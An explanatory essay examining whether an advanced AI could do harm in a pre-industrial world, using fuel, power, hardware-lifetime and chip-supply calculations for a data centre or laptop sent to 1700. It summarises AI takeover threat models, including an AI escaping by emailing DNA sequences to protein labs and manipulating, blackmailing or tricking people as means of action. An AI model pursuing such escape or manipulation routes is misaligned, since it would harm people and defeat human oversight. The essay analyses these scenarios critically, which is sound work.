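# Could an advanced AI do harm in a pre-industrial world?

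## The question and the argument it tests

People debating AI risk have used several thought experiments to examine whether an advanced artificial intelligence could do harm in a pre-industrial world, meaning a society without electricity, mass-produced machine parts or steam power in general use. In each, they imagine a modern AI, modern knowledge or an exceptional mind in such a society and consider what harm could follow.

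A barge unloads a crate in an English river town in 1700. Inside is a working computer with a capable AI model on its disk. The town has a watermill, a blacksmith, perhaps a clockmaker, and horses and boats to carry goods. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump two years ago, but nobody in the town has seen one. Any electricity for the computer must come from equipment in the crate. There is no other computer to contact, and no workshop anywhere in the world could replace a failed chip. While the power lasts, the model can still answer questions, write, plan and explain. What harm could come of that, and through whom?

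People ask this question because arguments about AI risk often go directly from "far more intelligent than us" to "far more powerful than us". That inference may well be sound in a world with power grids, chip factories and billions of connected machines. These are examples of physical infrastructure, which means the power supply, machines, materials, transport and trained workers an activity depends on. Imagining a world without them shows how much the inference depends on such infrastructure.

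### The 11th century against the 21st

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about machines smarter than people for more than twenty years, made this step in the argument in TIME on 29 March 2023. He was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and he thought six months was far too short. He worried about superintelligence, an AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. He wrote that humanity would lose totally against a hostile one, and compared the conflict to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15 (a program that beats every human player), "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century", and *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early relative of humans, fighting *Homo sapiens*.

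The chess game and the war between centuries illustrate different kinds of advantage. In chess, both players have the same pieces and the same legal moves, so skill decides the result. In the war, neither side is known to have an advantage in native intelligence. As far as anyone knows, a child born in 1050 had about the same amount of it as a child born today. The modern side's advantage is a thousand years of accumulated knowledge and everything people have built with it, such as steelworks, refineries, container ports and vaccine plants. The comparison includes these factories on the modern side. A modern army that arrived in 1050 without them could not replace the fuel and ammunition it brought.

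So the comparison is good evidence of what an industrial civilisation could do to a pre-industrial one, but much weaker evidence for the claim it has to support, which is about what a better mind could do with the tools already available.

Besides using the metaphor, Yudkowsky asks readers to picture an alien civilisation that thinks at millions of times human speed and is initially confined to computers. He then describes how it might get out. Someone can email DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins on demand, and the AI could use such proteins to build artificial life or molecular machines. He introduces this route with "In today's world", and he restricts his prediction of extinction to present conditions. The route needs working laboratories, payment systems, couriers and a power grid.

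If a computer proved nearly helpless in 1700, that would show that the danger he describes depends on the surrounding world as well as on the computer's intelligence. It would not refute his prediction, but anyone defending it would have to explain how the computer could do harm, as well as show that it was far more intelligent than people.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, attacks the same comparison. In his essay *2023* (Ball, 2026), he imagines a child with a fantastically high IQ raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, and doubts that the child would invent modern science. Ball is sceptical about AI doom, but one can distinguish intelligence from physical production without sharing his scepticism. *The industrial explosion*, an essay that takes very fast change seriously, starts from the premise that to transform the world quickly, AI would have to speed up physical production as well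 as become "super smart". It could do this, for instance, through robot factories that build more robot factories.

### Intelligence, knowledge and control

The word "capable" can refer to intelligence, knowledge or control, and a flat tyre on a country road shows the difference. Intelligence is skill at finding good explanations and plans from given information. A clever passenger who has never changed a wheel can use it to look at the nuts, the jack and the spare and work out what to do in what order. Knowledge is the facts and methods already available to an agent. A driver who has changed a dozen wheels can rely on it without being clever. Control is the set of actions an agent can actually carry out in the world. Without a jack, neither the passenger nor the driver has the control needed to change the wheel. A mechanic advising the driver by phone has more knowledge than anyone at the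 roadside, but can apply it only through the driver's actions.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines the distinction precisely. To compare the intelligence of two systems in some field, Luuk gives them the same accessible knowledge and computing budget, and each returns a ranked list of hypotheses. An agreed test accepts or rejects each hypothesis, and accepted hypotheses near the top of the list count for at least as much as those further down. The system with the higher average score over many problems is the more intelligent. Knowledge covers the relevant facts that a system can reach without running new experiments or getting past its permissions. Control depends on permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authority. Under these definitions, a system that hacks into a database first gains control,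 which then gives it more knowledge.

On this scheme, an agent's effect on the world depends first on its control. An agent that can neither act nor communicate has almost no effect, however much it knows, and someone with great control can do great damage with very little understanding. Luuk then models how much extra intelligence speeds up discovery, but the definitions are useful even if one rejects that model.

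These definitions are useful partly because a looser one can settle the question in advance. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026), who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. He later realized that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If "intelligent" means "powerful", we learn nothing from imagining a computer sent to 1700, because a machine that achieved nothing there would count as stupid.

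Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together. He points to Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. One reader objected that intelligence may be a strong input to power even if the most powerful people are not the cleverest, which seems right. Another, replying to the copy of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagined thousands of near-identical copies of one AI that combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. This reader expected such systems to win more and more control over the physical world if they had "the opportunity". That may be right, but the river town offers little opportunity.

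Opportunity here depends on having a means of action, which is anything that turns a decision into a physical effect, such as a robot, a networked machine or a person who follows advice. For the mechanic on the telephone, the driver is the means of action. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that an AI today would have many such means. The page *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists them. An AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or just ask them for help. With internet access, it could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker does from a keyboard. It could take control of robots, or it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

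In 1700, most of the technical half of that list disappears, because there is no remote work, no hacking, no robots and no biology laboratory. The methods that remain all work through people. An AI could still ask, trick or threaten them, and payment of a kind would also be possible, since a shipowner or an ironmaster would pay well for good advice.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison also applies in a pre-industrial world, but it proves less than it first seems to, because a crime boss usually has lieutenants, money and a reputation before he is imprisoned, while the computer on the quay would have to acquire all three by talking. The main dispute is over how far and how fast intelligence can be turned into control, and the versions of the thought experiment explore this by starting from different assumptions.

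| Version | Intelligence | Knowledge | Means of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centre or portable computer in 1700 | Modern AI | Modern | Townspeople who act on its advice |
| Time traveller without modern tools | Ordinary | Modern, as far as one memory holds it | Own hands, and anyone who listens |
| Brilliant mind of the period | Exceptional | Of the period | Own hands, and anyone who listens |
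| Small force that takes over a large society | Ordinary | Of the period | Soldiers, weapons, allies |
| Person whose words lead to mass harm | Ordinary | Of the period | Readers and followers |
| The same AI in 2026 | Modern AI | Modern | People, networked machines, robots |

### What has to be settled first

No one seems to have published a standard version of the hardware case, with a particular machine, a power supply and a date. Its details therefore have to come from separately published figures for power, fuel, hardware lifetimes and manufacturing. The closest published idea is from Willison (2025), a software developer who keeps a USB stick with a couple of open-weight models on it (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run offline) so that he could "help reboot society" after a collapse. His plan is benign, and it depends on finding laptops that survived the collapse,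 whereas in 1700 there were none.

The versions about people and minds do come from named authors or published texts. One is Ball's pupil of Aristotle. In *Cultural accumulation*, Katja Grace doubts that anyone sent back a thousand years would have a real chance of taking over the world. *The oracle's gift* outlines a story about a scholar in a medieval kingdom who comes to know everything. The king promptly puts him under house arrest, where only carefully vetted visitors can consult him, so he has almost no control despite his knowledge.

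The river town experiment first has to specify what arrives, because a data centre would test something different from a telephone running a small model, and an existing model something different from a superintelligence. An existing model runs on hardware that uses a measurable amount of power and has a limited life, so its prospects in 1700 can partly be calculated. A superintelligence is hypothetical, so people can attribute any plan to it. It helps to do the calculations for an existing model first and then ask which results a more intelligent model could change.

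What the neighbours can make depends on the date. Piekniewski (2019), in *Civilization from scratch*, imagines rebuilding technology from memory and gets stuck on wire, because a crude battery of copper and zinc is possible, but in pre-industrial times you would have to forge the wire yourself. That is roughly fair for the year 1000. By 1700, English workshops had long been drawing iron and brass wire for everyday goods, and the harder things to find would be long runs of insulated copper wire and anyone who saw a reason to make them.

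The outcome also depends on the power supply, which determines whether the machine runs for hours, days or years, and on the people around it. At least one person has to read what the screen shows, believe some of it and have enough standing in the town to get things done. The same crate could lead to different outcomes with a frightened crowd, a magistrate or an ambitious shipowner. The thought experiment is about what is possible, so it assumes a harmful intention. That intention may come from the machine or from the person helping it, and for most purposes it matters little which.

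A computer that is harmless for a week may do harm over thirty years. The relevant period can even be longer than the life of the hardware, because a clerk can copy answers from the screen onto paper, which will outlast the machine.

### Four levels of harm

The answer depends on the level of harm. The lowest level is injury to a few people, which requires one piece of bad advice and one person who acts on it. Mass death means thousands of victims or more, and without modern weapons it requires something that spreads or is organised, such as an epidemic, a famine or a war. Takeover means gaining lasting control of a society against the will of those who held it, which requires soldiers, officials and tax collectors who keep obeying after the initial shock wears off. Extinction means killing everyone, including, in 1700, the inhabitants of Hawaii, which no European ship is known to have reached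 by then.

These levels differ in kind rather than degree, so an answer for one may fail completely for the next. An epidemic can kill a third of a population without changing who rules the country, and a coup can change the ruler while killing almost nobody.

Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about levels of harm. Yudkowsky's claim in TIME concerns the death of every human and all other life on Earth. Ball denies that an AI could eradicate or enslave humanity, because doing so would take too many steps that need capital, hidden knowledge and dealings with systems that nobody can predict. Yet he also expects malicious use of AI to kill people in the coming years, perhaps on a catastrophic scale. These views are consistent because they concern different levels of harm. The same distinction applies to the river town. If a townsman used the computer's advice to poison his neighbours,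 that would refute the claim that an AI without infrastructure is harmless, but it would lend almost no support to the claim that such an AI could kill everyone.

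## A data centre in 1700 with backup generators

Suppose the river town receives a whole data centre instead of a crate. A data centre is a building full of computers with its own cooling and backup power. This one stands in a field by the river, with full fuel tanks and a modern AI model on its disks. It has no connection to a power grid and will receive no more fuel, so how long it can run depends first on how fast the computers use the fuel in its tanks.

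### The power budget of one rack

Most AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once). Manufacturers sell them in racks, cabinets about the size of a tall fridge. One recent rack, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 NVIDIA GPUs in 18 sliding trays. Lenovo, which sells a version, says it draws 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW. The lower figure is about as much power as 45 British kettles use when boiling at once.

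Pumps, fans and power conversion also use electricity. Adding 30 per cent for them, which is fairly generous for a liquid-cooled site, brings the total to about 176 kW, or 4,212 kWh a day. A litre of diesel releases about 10 kWh of heat, and a good generator turns about 37 per cent of that into electricity, so each kWh of electricity takes about 0.27 litres. Running the rack therefore takes roughly 1,140 litres a day, and a 10,000-litre tank lasts just under nine days.

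The next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, needs more power. NVIDIA describes it as "now in full production", and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for 227 kW of cooling per rack. Supermicro offers these racks in blocks of sixteen, with 1,152 GPUs and 5 MW of power per block. At full power, one block would burn about 32,000 litres of diesel a day. NVIDIA's figure for a large site is 40,000 GPUs in 100 MW, which would require almost 650,000 litres a day, or about twenty road tankers.

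### Twelve hours of fuel

Engineers design backup power on the assumption that the grid will soon come back. Batteries take over at once when the supply fails, but in supercomputing centres they mainly cover interruptions of a few minutes, according to Uptime Institute's *HPC supercomputing and traditional enterprise IT facilities operate very differently*. Most operators rely on diesel generators for longer failures.

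The Uptime Institute also runs a widely used rating system for data centres. All four of its tiers require at least 12 hours of generator fuel at "N" capacity, as the trade magazine Mission Critical reported when the institute adopted the rule. N is the amount of equipment needed to carry the full load, with nothing in reserve. Some owners require more fuel, such as the University of Florida (2025), whose general standard for new diesel generators calls for tanks that last 48 hours at full load or 96 hours at half load, whichever is less. In 1700, a data centre with Uptime's minimum would lose power within a day of arriving, and one with Florida's would have two days.

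Refuelling can be a problem even with modern supply chains. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reports that military conflicts in the Middle East raised diesel prices by up to 40 per cent in the United States and up to 80 per cent elsewhere. A modern operator can still buy diesel at the higher price, but in 1700 no refineries produced it.

Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) notes that one of the generator ratings in the international standard ISO 8528-1 has a limit of 200 hours a year, or just over eight days. Uptime's top two tiers require engines with no limit on consecutive hours. An engine with the lower rating could run past 200 hours, but any diesel engine needs fresh lubricating oil and new filters every few hundred hours, and the town could make neither to a modern standard.

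### Running one tray

Anyone who understood the fuel problem would switch off most of the data centre. To answer questions, a model needs enough memory for its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and some working space. The open-weight model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 501.3 billion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes at one byte each. Each tray in the Lenovo rack has four GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, so a single tray can hold the model and leave about 650 gigabytes for working space.

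One tray uses an eighteenth of the rack's power, which is 7.5 kW, or just under 10 kW with cooling. Running it would take about 63 litres of diesel a day, so the 10,000-litre tank would last more than five months. The operators would need a small generator to achieve this, because a big one running at a twentieth of its full load wastes much of its fuel. Without a small generator, they could run the whole rack for 80 minutes a day on the same amount of diesel.

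Reflection AI says Beam has "frontier level reasoning", but this is the company's own assessment. A model several times larger would need several trays and would use up the fuel several times faster. Even so, the reserve that runs a 100 MW site for 12 hours at full power is about 324,000 litres, enough on paper to run one tray for fourteen years. Stored diesel often starts to spoil after about a year, so most of that fuel would go bad before anyone could use it, unless the operators kept it clean and dry. Even with that loss, the data centre could answer questions for a year or more.

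### What the town could burn, turn or harness

When the diesel ran low, the engines could burn other oils. A small diesel engine ran on peanut oil at the Paris Exhibition of 1900, and plant and whale oils contain nearly as much heat per litre as diesel. But they are much thicker, so they spray badly from the injectors and leave carbon in the cylinders. Heating the oil first helps, as does saving some diesel to start and stop the engine.

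English merchants sold whale oil by the tun, which is about 950 litres, so a full rack would burn about 1.2 tuns a day. At an illustrative price of £20 a tun (the real price varied with the catch), a day's fuel would cost about £24. That is more than a labourer earned in a year, which was £15 at a shilling a day for 300 days. One tray would use about 24 tuns a year, costing £480, which a rich merchant could afford. A large bowhead whale might yield 10,000 litres, so the rack would need a whale about every nine days, and the tray two or three a year.

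Wood is easier to find. When it burns with too little air, it gives off a gas that contains carbon monoxide and hydrogen and can fuel an engine. Many European drivers ran cars and lorries this way during the Second World War, when petrol was short. At about 1.2 kg of dry wood per kWh, the rack would need five tonnes a day and the tray 280 kg. With the model's help, a blacksmith could probably build a crude gas producer from sheet iron. Removing the tar from the gas would be harder, and a diesel engine would still need a little oil to ignite the gas.

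The town's watermill provides motion without any fuel. Its power is the weight of water that falls each second, times the height of the fall, times the efficiency of the wheel. For half a cubic metre of water a second, a fall of three metres and a wheel that captures 60 per cent of the energy, the sum is:

1,000 kg/m³ × 9.81 m/s² × 0.5 m³/s × 3 m × 0.6 ≈ 8.8 kW

After losses in the gears and the generator, perhaps 7 kW of electricity would remain, close to what one tray draws without cooling and far below what a rack draws. The most famous water machine of the age was the Marly machine, which had fourteen large wheels on the Seine. Louis XIV's engineers finished it in the 1680s to supply the fountains of Versailles. If it lifted 3,000 cubic metres of water a day by about 160 metres, its useful output was around 55 kW, less than a third of what one rack needs with cooling.

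Horses would do worse. A horse working an eight-hour day averages about 500 watts, less than the 746 watts in one horsepower, and perhaps 400 of those would reach the computer as electricity.

| Source | Electrical output | For a whole rack (176 kW) | For one tray (10 kW) | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale or plant oil in a diesel engine | Close to the engine's normal output | 1,140 litres a day | 63 litres a day | Filters, injectors, lubricating oil |
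| Wood gas in a diesel engine | Somewhat below normal output | 5 tonnes of wood a day | 280 kg of wood a day | Gas producer, tar filter, some oil for ignition |
| Ordinary watermill | 7 kW | 25 mills | 1 or 2 mills | Small generator, gearing, speed control |
| Horse | 0.4 kW while it works | About 1,300 horses in three shifts | About 75 horses in three shifts | The same, plus fodder |

The generator sets include alternators, the parts that turn motion into electricity, so the town would not have to invent one. But a typical alternator turns 1,500 times a minute and a waterwheel perhaps ten, so a millwright would have to build gears that multiply the speed by about 150. A very large alternator might also waste more power through friction and magnetic losses than the mill could supply, so the operators would need a small one.

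The electricity also has to be steady. The trays accept only 47.5 to 51.5 volts, which the rack's power supplies produce from modern alternating current. The computer's demand rises and falls with its work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes instant swings of tens of megawatts during Meta's training runs, which strained the power grid. For the GB300 rack, NVIDIA added energy storage to the power supplies to smooth the demand. In the river town, the data centre's backup batteries could do much of this smoothing. A mill could charge them overnight, and the tray could run from them for part of the day.

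Cooling is one of the easier problems. About 90 per cent of the rack's heat goes into liquid. Just over three litres of water a second, warming by ten degrees, could absorb even the full 135 kW, and the river can supply that. Its silt must stay out of the narrow channels next to the chips, so the operators would run river water through one side of a heat exchanger and clean coolant through the other. One such coolant, according to DataCentreNews UK, is 75 per cent water and 25 per cent propylene glycol. After a leak, the town could distil more water but could not make the glycol, and plain water might let parts corrode or algae grow.

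One tray could therefore keep running after its diesel ran out if somebody in the town powered it. The work would need a mill or a woodyard, a smith, and a few people who followed the model's instructions for months. A full rack would take a large part of the district's horses, mills or timber, and nothing in 1700 could plausibly power a 100 MW site.

### How often the hardware fails

Large clusters of GPUs break down often. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and the memory attached to the GPUs caused 72.

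Newer clusters have the same problem. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later Meta training job with about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78 per cent of them. The researchers expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs.

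Nobody could repair the computer in 1700, but a small one should fail much less often than the very large machines behind most of these numbers. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a rack of 72 would have one about every 29 days at the Llama 3 rate and every 23 days at Lablup's. At the newer Meta rate, with eight GPUs to a server, the gap would be about 48 days. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an earlier and much worse Meta figure, an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, or about one every five days for a rack. On three of the four estimates, a rack with a 10,000-litre tank would probably run out of diesel before its first failure.

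A chip may also still work after an interruption. Lablup identified ten of its 17 failures from error codes in the GPU driver, and for each of those codes NVIDIA recommends restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. But some faults recur, and three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use.

Training stops so often because all the GPUs work in step, and one failure can halt thousands of them. Salpekar and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing the GPUs into groups that each train a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and restarts while the others carry on. At about 100,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent.

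A model that only answers questions is easier to keep running, because copies on different trays work independently. The rack could start with eighteen copies of a model like Beam, one per tray, and if seventeen trays failed, the last could still give answers of the same quality to fewer people. Even a single copy that fills a whole server can survive some GPU failures. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a serving system that redistributes the model's work after each failure and continues on the remaining GPUs, as long as they have enough memory to hold the model. Its tests used real failure records to simulate GPU failures across eight servers.

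The operators would do best to run one tray and keep the other seventeen switched off as spares. Pumps, fans, disks and power supplies would also wear out, and some serve the whole rack, so the rack would not necessarily last eighteen times as long as a single tray. Even a computer that needed far less power than a tray would stop for good once its chips failed.

Silent errors would be harder to deal with than breakdowns. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and some investigations took several days of manual work. In the town, a damaged GPU might introduce a wrong dose or measurement into an otherwise sensible answer. The operators could run important questions on two trays and compare the answers, though this would use more fuel.

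### What it could leave behind

A site that stays at full power and has only its 12-hour reserve would run for the shortest time. Twelve hours is still ample time for the model to give one piece of bad advice, which is all the lowest level of harm requires. Anything larger would depend on what people did over the following months or years, so the model would have to leave them information they could use after it shut down.

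Most data centres have an office, and the printer in it might do more for the model's lasting influence than another hundred GPUs, at least until the paper and toner ran out, because copying by hand is slow. A clerk who copies 20 words a minute for eight hours produces about 9,600 words a day. A 10,000-litre fuel tank would run a full rack for nine days, and in that time twenty clerks could copy about 1.7 million words, more than twice the length of the King James Bible. A modern office printer at 40 pages a minute would produce the same text in under two hours.

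The printer could also produce accurate drawings, maps and tables, which clerks copy badly. Local print shops could then make more copies without electricity. The law that had restricted English printing mainly to London and the two universities lapsed in 1695, so a press in a river town was legal by 1700, though still unusual. Once a few hundred copies were in circulation, cutting the power to the data centre would not remove them.

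The choice of what to print matters more than the quantity. A town that cannot bore an accurate cylinder could not use plans for a modern engine, and following even simpler instructions takes skills that no printed page fully conveys. While the power lasts, a smith can try a step, describe the cracked casting to the model and ask what went wrong, which a book does not allow. Nine days is enough for only a few rounds of trial and correction on anything that has to be forged, fermented or grown, while a year on one tray allows many more. The people who did the work would keep the skill after the tray failed.

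## A portable computer with solar panels

A laptop running an AI model draws about 100 watts, a hundredth of what one tray from the data centre needs with its cooling. Suppose the crate on the quay holds such a laptop with an open-weight model on its disk, along with three solar panels and a battery. The laptop needs no diesel, whale oil or watermill, and no crew to run it. One person could carry it upstairs and consult it for years, but would have to explain the panels on the roof to anyone who noticed them.

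### What fits on a laptop

To fit a model into a laptop's memory, developers store each parameter less precisely. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters. They would take up more than 55 GB at full precision, but less than 20 GB at about four bits each, as Raj explains in *Muse Glimmer*. A laptop with 24 or 32 GB of memory can run that smaller version. Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines Lab, is about the same size. Its developers showed it writing a working flight simulator in a few minutes on a MacBook Pro with no internet connection, according to the Russian article *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026).

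A model's speed depends mostly on how fast the computer can read its parameters from memory. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the computer has to read every parameter the model uses. Apple's M4 Max chip can read up to 546 GB a second. A model with 27 billion parameters at four bits each takes up about 15 GB, so the chip could produce at most 36 tokens a second. Real programs are slower, and 20 tokens a second is a reasonable estimate. Some models run faster because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Inkling, for example, has 26.4 billion parameters but reads the equivalent of 5.4 billion for each token.

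Edge0 (2026), a developer of models for personal computers, makes a much stronger claim, that a model with 145 billion parameters writes over 80 tokens a second on a laptop and uses at most 29 GB of memory. All the parameters would fit in that space only if each took up less than 1.6 bits. Otherwise the program must leave part of the model on the disk and fetch it as needed. No independent tester seems to have confirmed the speed, so the calculations below do not rely on it.

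A desktop workstation can hold much larger models for only slightly more power. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) tested several on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, which drew 140 watts. Each question took 150 to 260 seconds and used an estimated 5.9 to 10.3 watt-hours. The best local model passed 76 per cent of the tests, while three closed models running in data centres passed 83 to 89 per cent. A gaming computer would suit the town less well, because its graphics card alone can draw 575 watts.

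### How far it trails the best models

The gap between a laptop model and the best closed models depends heavily on the test. Willison (2026), the developer with the USB stick, runs the open-weight model Qwen3.8 27B on his laptop and in August 2026 called it "truly astonishing". It had scored 52, the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna, on the Intelligence Index, in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines the results of many tests.

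By late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) had rebuilt the index around harder tests, and 60 per cent of it now uses questions or answers that developers cannot see. The same Qwen model now scores 20 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

Half of the new index consists of coding and office work, which would matter little in a pre-industrial world. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. The research institute Epoch AI found that models on a single high-end gaming card match the best models of six to twelve months earlier, though it warned that developers may tune small models to particular tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's range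 puts the laptop one to two years behind the best models.

A lag of one or two years would hardly matter to a town in 1700. Small models already handle ordinary questions well. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), models running on local hardware successfully answered 88.7 per cent of single-turn chat and reasoning queries. Their more serious weakness is factual recall. A small model stores fewer facts and may make up a plausible answer when it lacks the right one, which nobody in 1700 could look up. The crate should therefore include a reference library. English Wikipedia, with pictures, takes up roughly 100 GB.

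### A day's work on 0.8 kWh

At 100 watts for eight hours, the laptop uses 0.8 kWh a day, about as much as a kettle uses in sixteen minutes. At 20 tokens a second, it writes

20 tokens/s × 28,800 s = 576,000 tokens

in that time, or about 430,000 English words. Four people reading all day could barely keep up with it, and copying it all out by hand would take 45 clerks.

Many models write out long workings before they answer, so a reader would never see much of that text. Qwen3.8 27B took 28.8 minutes per task on the new index, running at 64 tokens a second on rented servers. If the time per task rises in proportion to the drop in speed, the laptop would need about an hour and a half per task and could finish five a day. These tasks are demanding and have many steps, but a question about treating a fever would take a minute or two.

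A 400-watt household panel in southern England yields around 1 kWh on an average day, but only about 0.4 kWh in December. Three panels would power the laptop on most winter days, even after charging losses, and a 2 kWh battery would run it for two dark days. In June the same panels could run it day and night. A small hand-cranked or pedal generator would be a sensible backup, since a fit person can pedal at close to 100 watts for an hour or so.

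So fuel no longer limits how long the computer runs, and its parts do.

### What wears out

These figures are typical ratings and rules of thumb for modern parts, and nobody has tested them by running a laptop for twenty years in a damp house heated by open fires.

| Part | Rough life at eight hours a day | How it fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop's own battery | 3 years (about 1,000 full charges) | Loses capacity, sometimes swells | Run the laptop from the storage battery |
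| Storage battery (lithium iron phosphate) | 8 to 15 years | Loses capacity | Spare cells, or lead cells from local materials |
| Flash drive | Decades of light writing | Stored data fades, controller dies without warning | Several copies, rewritten every year |
| Fan | 10 years (about 30,000 hours) | Dust and soot, worn bearings | Spare fans, a cloth filter |
| Capacitors in chargers | 10 to 20 years | Liquid inside dries out | Spare chargers |
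| Connectors | 10,000 insertions | Bent or corroded contacts | Leave the cable in |
| Solar panels | 25 years or more | Lose 0.5 to 0.8 per cent of output a year | One extra panel |

Flash memory wears out mainly from writing, and running a model mostly involves reading. A typical 2-terabyte drive can take about 1,200 terabytes of writing. The laptop produces about 2 megabytes of text a day, so even with the computer's routine background writing, the drive would take many decades to reach that limit. If the model is too big for the working memory and the computer keeps moving data to the drive and back, the drive would reach the limit in just over three years at a terabyte of writing a day. Data that nobody rewrites can also fade over a decade or so as electric charge leaks from the cells, so the owner should copy the model onto a fresh part of the drive once a year and check the copy for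 errors.

Heat does most of the damage to capacitors, which smooth the current in chargers and power supplies. The common type lasts about twice as long for every 10°C cooler it runs. A capacitor rated for 2,000 hours at 105°C should therefore last about 32,000 hours at 65°C, or eleven years at eight hours a day.

The damage from damp is harder to estimate. In a river town, moisture can condense on the circuit board when someone carries a cold computer into a warm kitchen, and the metal contacts slowly corrode. Storing the computer in a tight wooden chest with a pot of fresh quicklime, which absorbs water, would help a good deal. Every lime kiln in England produced quicklime in 1700.

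The town could also replace the storage battery. In 1859 the French physicist Gaston Planté made the first lead-acid battery from two sheets of lead in dilute sulphuric acid. Plumbers in 1700 worked with lead, and apothecaries sold the acid as oil of vitriol. The first home-made cells would be heavy and hold little charge, but the townspeople could use the model's instructions to improve the plates by charging them repeatedly.

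A laptop will work until it develops a fault nobody can fix, such as a dead processor or a cracked joint under a memory chip. If the chance of such a fault is 10 per cent a year, which is a guess, the laptop has a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years, 35 per cent for ten and 12 per cent for twenty. At that rate, a plausible working life for one machine is five to ten years.

Complete spare laptops extend the kit's working life the most. With three identical spares, used one after another, the chance of having a working computer after twenty years rises from 12 to about 84 per cent. That calculation ignores ageing in storage, so 15 to 25 years is a fairer estimate of how long the whole kit would last. The next most useful spares are extra drives with copies of the model, followed by chargers and cables. Another solar panel adds little, because the first three will probably outlast every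 computer in the crate.

Spares kept in the same room don't protect against theft, fire or a frightened crowd. If the yearly risk of such a loss were 3 per cent, an illustrative figure, the owner would have about an even chance of losing everything within 23 years, unless some of the machines were in another house. A laptop would be easy to steal, and a thief who didn't understand it could still sell the glass and metal.

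### Replacing one failed chip

If the last processor failed, then to replace it the town would need a supply chain, meaning the linked suppliers of the materials, parts and tools used to make a processor.

The raw material for the panels' silicon is quartz sand. Manufacturers heat it with carbon in an electric furnace at about 2,000°C, which yields silicon that is roughly 99 per cent pure. They turn this into a liquid, trichlorosilane, distil it many times and then recover the silicon on hot rods. The recovered silicon has less than one foreign atom in a billion. Nobody isolated silicon until more than a century after 1700.

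The next step is to melt the pure silicon, dip a small seed crystal into it and pull the seed slowly upwards, so that a single large crystal grows. Saws cut the crystal into wafers, and polishing machines make them almost perfectly flat. A wafer 30 centimetres across weighs only 128 grams, so purity is harder to achieve than quantity. Chip factories also need photoresists (coatings that change when light hits them) and dozens of gases, several of which are poisonous or can catch fire in air. A trace of metal in any of these can ruin the chip.

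Lithography then prints the circuit on the wafer with light. For the most advanced chips, factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines. ASML gives the wavelength as 13.5 nanometres and the resolution of its newest models as 8 nanometres. A good clockmaker in 1700 might work to a tenth of a millimetre, which is 12,500 times coarser. Lenses absorb EUV light, so the machine steers it with mirrors. According to Winston, who writes about the chip industry, the light reflects about eleven times and each mirror returns at most 70 per cent of it, so at most about 2 per cent reaches the wafer.

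Such a machine has about 100,000 parts and travels in roughly 40 freight containers, according to Penn in *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*. ASML buys about 80 per cent of the materials from other companies. It has 5,100 suppliers in total, according to its 2025 annual report, as cited by Silicon Canals. That figure covers the whole company, so it overstates the number behind a single machine, but it leaves out the suppliers' own suppliers. Winston found only one qualified supplier for each of the hardest parts. If each of the 5,100 suppliers had only 50 workers, together they would employ 255,000 people, about one in twenty of England's population in 1700, when most people there had to farm.

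Besides lithography, chipmaking involves many other kinds of step, such as depositing thin films, etching them away and implanting atoms. An advanced wafer goes through about a thousand steps over several months. Chipmakers do this work in clean rooms, because one speck of dust can spoil a circuit. The strictest class of clean room in common use allows 35 particles of half a micrometre or larger in a cubic metre of air, and ordinary room air can hold a million times as many. Each step also has to be extremely reliable. If each of a thousand steps succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, about 37 per cent of the chips survive, but if each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, only one chip in 23,000 does.

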